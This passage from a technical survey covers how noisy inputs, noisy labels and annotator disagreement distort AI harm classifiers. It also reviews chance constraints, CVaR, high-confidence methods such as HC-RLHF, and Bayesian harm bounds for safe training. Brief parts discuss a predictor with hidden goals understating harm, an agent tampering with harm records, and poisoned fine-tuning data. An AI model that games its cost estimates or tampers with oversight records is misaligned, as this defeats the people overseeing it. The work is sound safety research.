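Ting also notes that input noise is usually negligible for language models, because the words of a request reach a harm classifier exactly as the user typed them. Attenuation becomes a concern when the model relies on an input that a sensor or another model has to estimate, such as the user's age or expertise.

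### When the flattened fit is correct

The robot's cost model failed because its inputs became more accurate after training. If the company had kept the cheap sensor, a slope of 0.5 would have been right. On that sensor, a reading of 2 comes, on average, from an impact of severity 1, because high readings are partly due to upward errors. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, point out that the smaller slope by definition gives the best linear prediction from the noisy input, so anyone who only wants such predictions can ignore attenuation. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) criticises earlier research for training on noisy inputs and then making predictions for error-free ones, which is a different task.

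The attenuation factor is also the weight that Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse puts on a noisy estimate. On noisy readings, a slope of 0.5 is biased but predicts harm better than the unbiased slope of 1. It gives the correct average harm for each reading and halves the mean squared error, from 1 to 0.5.

Even a prediction that correctly gives the average harm for a reading leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the true harm has a standard deviation of about 0.71 around it. The table compares several rules. An impact is harmful if its severity is above 1.

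| Inputs in use | Rule | Share of impacts forbidden | Share of harmful impacts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Slope 0.5, forbid scores above 1 | 2% | 86% |
| Accurate | Slope 1, forbid scores above 1 | 16% | 0% |
| Noisy | Slope 0.5, forbid scores above 1 | 8% | 67% |
| Noisy | Slope 1, forbid scores above 1 | 24% | 32% |
| Noisy | Slope 0.5, forbid if the chance of harm above 1 exceeds 10% | 45% | 11% |

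With noisy inputs, "correcting" the slope to 1 catches more harmful impacts, but only because it happens to add a safety margin. It forbids any impact with more than a 24% chance of exceeding the limit, which treats a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who wants to weigh misses against false alarms in a particular ratio should keep the slope at 0.5 and use the whole distribution. The 10% rule does this, but it forbids nearly half of all impacts. Reducing both misses and false alarms would require a better sensor.

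Attenuation also matters when a system controls the true input, because, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain, the flattened slope understates the effect of changing that input. If a planner speeds up the robot, raising the true severity of an impact by 2, harm rises by 2, but the flattened model predicts a rise of only 1. A search for the most productive plan would then accept impacts that are too severe.

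The errors so far are classical errors, which are unrelated to the true value. With Berkson error, the true value varies around the recorded one, so x = w + u with u unrelated to w. This happens if an engineer records a robot's speed setting but its actual speed drifts around that setting, or if a developer records a group's average age for each user in it. The covariance of w and y is then β·Var(w), and dividing it by Var(w) gives β. Berkson error adds uncertainty but doesn't change the slope, so scaling the slope up to correct for attenuation would make it too steep.

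### Why a safety margin cannot restore a slope

The usual corrections for classical error require an estimate of the error's size, which can be obtained by measuring some cases twice. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the covariance of the readings equals Var(x). In the robot example, this covariance is 1 and the variance of a single reading is 2, so the attenuation factor is 1/2 = 0.5.

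Regression calibration uses this information to replace each reading with the best guess of the true input, which here is half the reading. Fitting harm to these guesses gives the correct slope of 1, because the true severity varies around the best guess and the classical error becomes a Berkson error. The resulting harm model doesn't depend on the sensor, so when the company installs accurate sensors, it can keep the model and skip the conversion.

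In simulation-extrapolation, the developer adds extra noise to the inputs, measures how much the slope falls, and extrapolates back to the slope with no noise. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the robot's readings lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.33, and a variance of 2 lowers it to 0.25. A quadratic curve through these three points gives only 0.75 at zero noise, so the method still understates harm unless the developer picks a better curve.

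According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, researchers can use both methods without repeat measurements if they assume a value for the error variance. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers diet research, notes that regression calibration also needs a linear relationship between the rough and reference measurements, with constant scatter around it. The best method for curved relationships is less clear, and *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* describes a planned blinded comparison.

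A developer might hope to use an asymmetric loss instead. In the robot example, every prediction is equally uncertain, so linlin and linex loss each add a constant to the score. Linex loss with a = 2 happens to add 0.5, so a clean impact of severity 1 scores exactly 1 and the boundary is in the right place.

That is a coincidence. If the developer treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm and uses linlin loss, the shift is 0.91, and the system forbids 43% of clean impacts when only 16% are harmful. Even the shift of 0.5 works for only one limit. If the company raises the limit from 1 to 2, the shifted model forbids only impacts above severity 3 and misses 94% of those it should forbid. The shift also leaves differences between scores at half their true size, which matters whenever training weighs harm against reward.

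With more than one input, shifting the score by a constant may not work even for a single limit. Suppose harm is the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance, speed and sharpness, and the sensor measures speed exactly but sharpness with the same noise as before. The fitted score is speed plus half of sharpness. Act D has a speed of 0 and a sharpness of 1.5, so its harm is 1.5 but its score on clean inputs is 0.75. Act E has a speed of 1.5 and a sharpness of −1, so its harm is only 0.5 but its score is 1. Any constant large enough to forbid D also forbids E, because the boundary has the wrong angle. The developer can't learn how to correct that angle from any choice of error penalties.

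### Inputs that a model has to infer

When harm depends on what a user believes or intends, chatbots rely on noisy inputs. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analysed this case mathematically in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. In their setup, people compare two interactions, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reward depends on hidden states, such as a user's goals. The learner infers these states with an imperfect model of how they change, then fits the reward model to its inferences as if they were correct.

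Zolnouri and Cayci proved an upper bound on the error of the fitted reward. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The other parts depend on errors in the inferred states, which more comparisons do not directly reduce. If the inference error is ε, the first part falls to the level of the rest after roughly 1/ε comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After that, a developer would do better to improve the inferences than to pay for more annotations. The actual error could be smaller than the bound.

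The usual corrections can also fail if the system's own decisions depend on the noisy inputs. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) studies systems that choose an action from a noisy description of the situation and learn from the result, such as a phone-based programme for people quitting smoking that has to estimate from sensor data whether a user is stressed. Subtracting the known error variance works if the system takes the same action every time. If it chooses actions based on the noisy readings, each action is associated with particular kinds of error, and the correction gives wrong answers however much data there is. A chatbot that answers only when a request looks mild would have the same problem, because the requests it answered would include too many whose severity it had underestimated. The paper's solution gives each record a weight based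 on how likely the system was to take that action, which requires some randomness in the system's choices.

### Random errors in labels

Random errors in a numerical harm label add scatter around the line without flattening its slope, and the scatter averages out with more data. Errors in yes-or-no labels and preferences have a different effect, because each one turns an answer into its opposite.

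Suppose an annotator prefers a response with probability p, but the recorded choice is wrong with probability ε. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the probability that the record favours that response as

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

When 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 10%), a true preference of 90% becomes 82%, and the gap in Bradley-Terry scores falls from 2.2 to 1.5. A preference of 99% becomes 89%, and the gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1. The measured gap can't exceed 2.2, however much worse one response is. In a cost model trained on comparisons, flips therefore shrink the difference between serious and catastrophic harm more than the difference between mild and moderate harm.

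Annotators can also be less sensitive to quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulated this by halving every difference between scores, which lowers the share of correct labels for a typical clear pair from 90% to 75%. This kind of noise shrinks all gaps by the same factor.

However, a high rate of "wrong" preferences need not cause any shrinkage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels favoured the worse response, yet the reward models improved with more data in much the same way as without noise. The labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, which already allows for inconsistent choices between similar responses. Flipped labels do lasting damage when they are added to this inconsistency. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, cite earlier work on simulated robots in which corrupting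 10% of preferences severely reduced performance.

Cheng and colleagues handle labelling errors by discarding labels that strongly contradict the reward model and reversing those that contradict it most. This could be dangerous for a harm boundary, because a correct label on a rare harmful response that looks harmless would also contradict the reward model. Xu and colleagues instead model the probability that a label was flipped, estimating it separately for each pair of responses from features such as their length. Their method can also in effect reverse a label, if it estimates that a flip is more likely than not.

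Random label flips don't move a harm classifier's 50% threshold, because a request with a 50% chance of being harmful still has a 50% chance of being labeled "harmful". This may be why *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that a small classifier kept a high F1 even after a large share of its training labels were corrupted at random. That classifier picks whichever label scores higher, which amounts to a 50% threshold. Random flips would affect a 10% threshold much more. If 10% of labels are flipped in each direction, response A, which has a 0.6% chance of being harmful, has a 10.5% chance of being labeled "harmful", so the system forbids it.

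### Errors in one direction

Label errors often run mostly one way. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the general formula for errors that depend only on the true class. If annotators mark harmful items as harmless with probability α, and harmless items as harmful with probability β, a true probability p becomes

(1 − α − β)p + β.

The next table shows the true probability of harm above which a system forbids a response if the developer ignores the label errors.

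| Label errors | With a 50% threshold | With a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 10% in each direction | 50% | 0% |
| 20% of harmful items marked harmless | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% of harmless items marked harmful | 37.5% | Forbids everything |

*Protect* (2025) describes a set of safety classifiers for businesses. A larger AI model rechecked their training labels and disagreed with about 21% of them. Most of the changed labels had marked harmless items as failures. The larger model could be wrong too, but if it was mostly right, a classifier trained on the original labels would have been conservative by accident.

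With noisy labels, unlike noisy inputs, changing the loss can correct for the errors exactly. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that a developer who knows the error rates can construct a loss that produces the same classifier from the corrupted labels as the original loss would from correct ones. For a calibrated classifier, moving the threshold has the same effect. If 20% of harmless items are mislabeled, the 10% rule needs a threshold of 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%. The correction makes the system less cautious in this case. Its size depends on how often annotators make mistakes, not on how bad a miss is.

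### Disagreement about harm

Real label errors rarely occur at one fixed rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes models in which the rate depends on the example, commonly on how close it lies to the boundary. Harm labels seem to follow this pattern. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabeled 1,275 requests from a public dataset, choosing ones that a classifier had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of requests. Agreement between the new annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Disagreement would be lower for ordinary requests, but the borderline ones determine where the boundary goes.

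Some of this disagreement isn't error. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about requests in the middle-to-high range, and part of the disagreement was systematic. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. The effect was small on average, with personal traits alone explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher average harm scores than men.

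Hiring more annotators of the same kind won't remove differences like these, and a correction for random flips would wrongly treat them as mistakes. The developer has to decide whose judgment the harm score should estimate before anyone can say whether the score is biased. Averaging may also hide disagreement. Two requests can both average 50, one because every rater gave it 50 and the other because half gave it 0 and half gave it 100. A cost model trained on the averages would give both requests the same score, although half the raters gave the second the highest possible harm rating.

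## Chance constraints and high-confidence limits on harm

Noisy inputs, noisy labels and disagreements between annotators make harm scores uncertain. A developer who wants the decision rule to account for this uncertainty has to specify exactly what the system must achieve. For example, "harm stays below the limit with 90% confidence" could apply to a single response or to the average over all responses, and a single response can need a margin more than 60 times as large.

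### Four kinds of limit

Let C be the harm score of a response, with scores above zero forbidden.

An average limit, such as Safe RLHF's, requires the average harm score to be at most zero (E[C] ≤ 0). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a formula for Safe RLHF's training in which every unit of harm carries the same penalty, so ten responses that score +1 count the same as one that scores +10.

A chance constraint requires P(C > 0) ≤ α, where α is the share of violations that the developer will tolerate. Charnes and Cooper gave the idea its name in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). If C is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the constraint becomes

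μ + zσ ≤ 0,

where z is 1.28 for α = 10%. The left side is the 90% quantile, so for a single response with an uncertain score, this is the 10% rule that allows response A and forbids response B.

A third kind of limit applies to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For normally distributed scores and α = 10%, CVaR equals μ + 1.75σ.

Finally, a developer can require high confidence that an average limit holds. Here the probability is over the data used to estimate the average, not over the harm of individual responses. With n scored responses, the estimated average has a standard error of σ/√n, so the margin is zσ/√n.

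The table compares the four limits for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, using 90% confidence, the worst 10% of responses and a sample of 4,000.

| Kind of limit | Margin | Highest average score allowed | Share of responses that are harmful at that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| High confidence in the average | 0.02 | −0.02 | 49% |
| Chance constraint | 1.28 | −1.28 | 10% |
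| CVaR | 1.75 | −1.75 | 4% |

More test data shrink the margin on the average toward zero but don't affect the margins in the last two rows. Suppose a chatbot's responses have an average score of −0.5. A test on 4,000 of them would almost certainly confirm that the average is below the limit, even though 31% of the chatbot's responses are harmful.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that this problem also arises when scores aren't normally distributed. Even if scores can't be negative, a limit of 0.1 on the average allows almost 10% of responses to score above 1. If scores can be negative, as in most cost models, limiting the average doesn't limit the share of harmful responses. For example, if 90% of responses score +1 and 10% score −10, the average is −0.1.

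A chance constraint has a different weakness. It ignores how harmful the violations are. If 95% of responses score −1 and 5% score +100, the system satisfies a 10% chance constraint, but the CVaR of the worst 10% is 49.5, far over the limit.

A chance constraint is also stricter when it applies to each response than when it applies to all of them together. If 950 of a system's responses are certain to be harmless and 50 are certain to be harmful, the system meets a 10% limit on the share of harmful responses, but a 10% limit on each response's chance of being harmful would require it to block the 50. A system that meets the limit on each response will also approximately meet the limit on the share, provided its probabilities are calibrated and it produces a large number of responses.

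### High confidence in an average limit

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished chatbot meets its average limit. Chittepu and colleagues address this with high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (HC-RLHF). It is a Seldonian algorithm, a type Philip Thomas and colleagues described in 2019. Such an algorithm guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the model it returns respects a limit. The user chooses δ, and the algorithm can also return no model.

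HC-RLHF uses an ordinary cost model and puts the caution in the constraint. The researchers divide the prompts into a large set for training and a smaller set for a final test. Training maximises reward under the constraint

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit.

K depends on δ, the batch size B and the number of test prompts n:

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n,

where t and t′ are both close to 1.28 for δ = 0.1. Without the factors 4 and 2, each term would be an ordinary confidence margin. Chittepu and colleagues inflate the margins because training evaluates many versions of the chatbot on the same prompts, which invites the optimiser's curse. They chose the two factors because these gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in experiments.

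With batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. If costs are normally distributed, a chatbot can satisfy even this inflated constraint while 31% of its responses score above the limit. The standard deviation also counts variation among harmless responses. When K is 0.5, the formula for the training signal gives a lower value to a response that becomes more harmless once its cost is more than two standard deviations below average.

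The trained chatbot then answers the test prompts, which played no part in its training, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF returns the chatbot only if

average test cost + t′ × standard deviation/√n ≤ limit.

Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the earlier model.

HC-RLHF can return a chatbot that exceeds the limit only if the test's upper bound is below the limit while the true average is above it. The upper bound is then below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound on the probability holds even if training goes badly, which only makes "No Solution Found" more likely. The test therefore provides the guarantee, and the margin in the training constraint affects how often the method succeeds.

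However, the guarantee covers only one test. Suppose a developer responds to each failure by training another chatbot and testing it on fresh prompts. If each chatbot is barely over the limit and has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%.

The test also assumes that the average of the scores is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 scores unless some scores are extreme but very rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 scores +1,000 and the rest average −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The true average is +0.05, but a sample of 4,000 responses will include no extreme score 67% of the time, so the chatbot will pass about 65% of the time instead of the intended maximum of 10%.

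Chittepu and colleagues give an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the scores have known upper and lower limits, but its margin is larger. For 4,000 responses with scores ranging from −20 to +20, the Hoeffding margin is 0.68, while the standard margin is 0.10 if the standard deviation is 5.

### How HC-RLHF performed

Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate by running the method 30 times with δ = 0.1, a limit of zero and 1,000 training prompts. All 30 chatbots passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs, so the result supports the guarantee. But the method never returned "No Solution Found", so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches harmful chatbots.

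They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, training each method once per limit. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12, as we would expect from a method that trains with an extra margin. Safe RLHF might have met the stricter limits if the developer had set its training limit lower to leave room, but without a final test, nobody would know how much room to leave.

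A GPT-4-class model compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF chatbots on 100 test prompts. For chatbots based on Llama 3.2 3B, it preferred HC-RLHF's response for helpfulness on 55% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. The remaining prompts were ties. Results for Qwen2.5 3B were similar, at 57% to 29% for helpfulness and 49% to 33% for harmlessness.

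A stricter constraint should normally make a chatbot less helpful, so the gain in helpfulness probably has another cause. It may be the training algorithm, because Safe RLHF normally uses PPO, while HC-RLHF used a variant of REINFORCE, an older algorithm. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that high-confidence constraints improve helpfulness.

### What the guarantee does not cover

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the scores of the learned cost model. If those scores understate harm by 0.5 on average, a chatbot with an average score of −0.3 passes easily, even though its true average is +0.2. A larger test set would make the developer more confident in the −0.3 without correcting the error.

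Such an error is likely because training pushes the chatbot toward responses that the cost model scores too low. The test can't detect this, since it uses new prompts but the same cost model. A test with fresh human labels, or at least with a second cost model trained on different data, would be more informative.

It is also unclear what the limit means, because HC-RLHF's cost model has no fixed zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a cost model of the same kind and found that its chatbot's average cost was already about zero before safety training. If HC-RLHF's cost model behaved similarly, a limit of zero required only that the finished chatbot be no worse on average than the one it started from, which would help to explain why all 30 runs passed.

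The same finding makes returning no solution a weaker safeguard. This outcome counts as safe in the proof, but if the developer then goes back to the earlier model, users get that model's responses. In the 2026 experiments, the cost model classified only 55% of its responses as safe.

Finally, the guarantee applies only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts can change, for example when people reword harmful requests to avoid detection. Attackers look for prompts on which the chatbot does badly, so its average performance on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how it handles attacks.

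### Limiting the worst responses

Several researchers have replaced the limit on the average with one that focuses on the worst responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. Calculating this average, the CVaR, separately for each prompt prevents good answers to easy prompts from hiding bad answers to difficult ones.

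Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues work with the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, compares the chatbot with its earlier version at every quantile: median cost with median cost, 90% quantile with 90% quantile, and so on. The developer can weight the quantiles. Equal weights make the comparison depend on the difference in average cost, while putting all the weight on the top quantiles gives CVaR.

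The constraint requires the weighted sum of the improvements to reach a set value. It doesn't subtract anything for quantiles that got worse, so with equal weights a chatbot could satisfy it by making harmless responses more harmless while its worst responses deteriorated. The proof that risk falls therefore requires the deteriorations to be small. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that they usually approach zero by the end of training.

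In the experiments, the cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost but a lower cost among its worst responses, as intended. It also scored lower on helpfulness. A version that weights all quantiles equally produced 92% safe responses, no better than Safe RLHF.

These percentages come from the same cost model that the chatbots were trained against, so the results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, are more informative. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's HarmBench responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, a difference within the variation between training runs. A version whose weights rise exponentially toward the worst quantiles did better. Its responses were rated less harmful on 28% of prompts and more harmful on 20%, and it was about as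 helpful as Safe RLHF. So emphasising the worst responses seems to help a little with unfamiliar attacks, but the most extreme weighting isn't clearly the best.

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to a different problem. Fine-tuning a chatbot on new data can weaken its safety training, especially if someone has slipped harmful examples into the data. They take 5,000 prompts with safe answers and measure how much the logarithm of each answer's probability drops during fine-tuning. The constraint allows a drop of more than 0.1 for at most 5% of the answers.

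Training can't use this count directly, because a small change in the chatbot usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each violation with the ramp

max(1 + β(Δ − 0.1), 0),

which is always at least 1 when Δ exceeds 0.1. The average of the ramp is therefore never lower than the share of violations, and keeping it below 5% guarantees the original constraint on those answers.

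This practical version is more conservative than the original chance constraint. With β = 10, the value they used, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the average of the positive drops must not exceed 0.005. If every answer's Δ were 0.01, the chatbot would break this rule even though no answer came near the threshold of 0.1. The rule is also slightly stricter than a CVaR limit, since it implies that the worst 5% of answers have an average Δ of at most 0.1.

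They also describe an exponential replacement, exp(β(Δ − 0.1)). Some algebra turns the resulting constraint into

(1/β)·log E[exp(βΔ)] ≤ 0.1 − (1/β)·log(1/0.05).

The left side is the best estimate under linex loss, so a developer could arrive at the same calculation by choosing an asymmetric loss or by making a chance constraint easier to train with.

In the main experiments, the researchers added one harmful example for every two examples of the fine-tuning budget. They then gave the chatbot 700 harmful prompts and used a classifier to measure the share that drew a harmful response. When Qwen 3.5 4B was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning raised this share from 35% to 55%, while the constrained method kept it at 34% and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On school mathematics, the constrained method held the share at 36%, but its accuracy reached only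 27%, compared with 63% for ordinary fine-tuning.

A constraint relative to an earlier model can only preserve the safety that model had. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 79% of the prompts before the final fine-tuning and to 78–79% after fine-tuning with the constraint. The constraint also applies to the probability of fixed answers, not to what the chatbot writes itself. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future work could score the chatbot's own responses with a reward model, but the constraint would then depend on the reward model's errors.

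### Cautious but plausible theories

These methods rely on a single cost model or a fixed set of examples. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that has many theories about the world and doesn't know which is correct. Each theory gives a probability that an act will cause harm, and the system uses Bayes' rule to compute each theory's posterior probability from the data so far.

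The ordinary Bayesian estimate averages the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the correct theory has a low posterior probability, this average may be far below the true risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible. Taking the highest prediction from any theory at all would be safe but useless, because some far-fetched theory will predict harm from almost anything.

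They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Share of the probability down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 26% |
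| 3 | 5% | 60% | 5% |

The weighted average is about 5%, so a system with a 10% limit would allow the act. With α = 0.1, only the top two theories are plausible, so the bound is 5% and the system still allows the act. With α = 0.02, the third theory is also plausible, and the bound rises to 60%.

The guarantee holds because, under Bayes' rule, the inverse of the correct theory's posterior probability doesn't rise on average when the data come from that theory. The chance that it ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the correct theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. If α is smaller than that product, the correct theory stays among the plausible ones, and the highest risk that any of them predicts is at least the true risk. This holds at every step and for every act, even if the system's own choices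 affect the data it sees.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed source. The system finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, though the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the table, this is the third theory, so the system would again forbid the act.

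The theories can also cover tampering. Under one theory, the recorded labels show whether harm occurred, while under another they show only whether somebody recorded it. The two make identical predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't favour either. With a small enough α, both remain plausible, and if interfering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the system can avoid interfering even the first time.

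### The cost of the Bayesian bound

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Some actions earn more than others, but an episode ends in an explosion if a single reward is too high. There are 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards.

With δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001. When α was close to zero, the agent rejected almost every action, so it rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and often died. For values in between, it did about as well as an agent that used the ordinary weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

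The researchers also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. With large values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the bound was usually too low. A developer who checked only the overall success rate would miss these failures.

The agent using the ordinary average had no deaths when the limit on the probability of harm was strict enough. This supports leaving the estimate unadjusted and applying caution in the decision, at least when the agent's list of theories is complete and it can calculate their probabilities exactly. Those conditions are much harder to meet outside a game.

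The experiment also included an agent that knew the true risk of every action. With a limit of 10% per action, even this agent often died, because risks accumulate. If every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 25 actions is 93%. Keeping the total at 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per action. A chance constraint on each action should therefore account for how many actions the system will take.

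Bengio and colleagues list obstacles to using the bound in practice. Nobody knows how to calculate the posterior probabilities for realistic theories, and the correct theory must be among those considered from the start. A neural network that approximates the probabilities will make errors, which an agent might learn to exploit. Bengio and colleagues also have no limit on how much the bound can overstate harm, since some theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless acts.

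The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims for an estimate without deliberate bias. It proposes training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian average as honestly as possible, with no reward for the effects of its predictions. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. If silence carries a 1% chance of harm and answering carries a 3% chance, the increase is about 1.1. The guardrail compares answering with silence because refusing to answer can also lead to harm.

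They prove, under assumptions about training, that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to emerge. To cause a disaster that requires many steps, a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few predictors do this by chance, and training doesn't favour those that do. The guarantee covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse, hazards that the data give no reason to expect, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. The 2024 bound was meant to protect against some of those errors, so the later proposal needs a cautious threshold to protect against them.

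### High or low cost estimates while learning

An agent that learns by acting can reduce its uncertainty by collecting data, but doing so may cause harm. Two algorithms address this problem by biasing their estimates of harm in opposite directions.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume that the agent starts with a cautious policy that is safe but earns little reward. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try other actions as long as it could still return to the cautious policy without exceeding its cost limit. Before each action, it adds

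cost so far + predicted cost of the action and of following the cautious policy afterwards + a penalty for uncertainty.

If the total reaches the limit, the agent must switch to the cautious policy. For example, suppose the limit is 25, the harm so far is 10 and the predicted remaining harm is 8. With an uncertainty penalty of 9, the total is 27, so the agent must use the cautious policy. After more data have reduced the penalty to 3, the total is 21 and the agent can go ahead.

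The penalty in SOOPER shrinks only if the agent visits uncertain places, so SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward during planning. Uncertainty therefore counts against an action when the agent checks safety and in its favor when the agent decides what to explore. The agent plans in a learned simulation, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over in reality.

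Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The limit applies to expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated. In practice, their algorithm, SOOPER, measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and these networks can all share the same error.

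SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks in the main comparison, where the agents moved from an inaccurate simulator to the true environment. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled car driving around three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while meeting the safety constraint.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, don't assume a safe policy. An agent that knows nothing and treats every unfamiliar situation as dangerous would have no permitted action, so their algorithm, SUCBVI, deliberately underestimates cost. It treats a state as unsafe only if

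average observed cost − √((2/n)·log(SK/δ)) > limit,

where n is the number of visits to the state, S is the number of states and K is the number of episodes. It then works backwards to find states from which every action might lead to an unsafe one. For instance, a self-driving car has to brake well before it reaches an obstacle.

Their measure of harm adds up the amount by which cost exceeds the limit at each step and counts steps below the limit as zero. Safe steps therefore can't offset dangerous ones, whereas they can under a limit on average cost. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with time, the total violation after T steps is at most proportional to √(ST). Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles this bound, so the average violation per step falls toward zero. Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general.

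The early violations can still be substantial. With 20 states, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.1, SUCBVI needs about 610 visits to identify a state whose cost is 0.2 above the limit, for a total violation of about 122. A state whose cost is only 0.1 above the limit does less harm per visit but causes a larger total violation, about 244, because identifying it takes about 2,440 visits.

Low estimates of harm are reasonable when a system is learning about small harms it can observe and correct, such as mildly rude replies, but they make no sense for a harm that is unacceptable even once. A chatbot can usually avoid such harms by using high estimates and treating refusal as its cautious policy, provided that refusing is itself safe.

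## Pessimistic reward models and unfamiliar cases

Most chatbots are trained to respect harm limits and also to maximise the score from a reward model, which is least reliable for responses unlike any that annotators have compared. Some researchers therefore make the reward model pessimistic, so that it understates reward where its estimates are uncertain.

Subtracting 0.6 from every reward changes no choice, because the system compares rewards only with each other. Adding 0.6 to every harm score does block some responses that would otherwise be allowed, because the system compares each harm score with zero.

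The same is true of RLHF with its usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Ideally, this training gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Subtracting a constant from every reward multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one. Pessimism about reward therefore has an effect only if it lowers some rewards more than others.

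### Three ways to lower an uncertain reward

In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n responses and the system shows the user the one with the highest reward. Suppose n is three and an ensemble of four reward models scores the responses as follows.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus one standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
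| G | 1.6, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.23 |
| H | 0.0, 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 2.70 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

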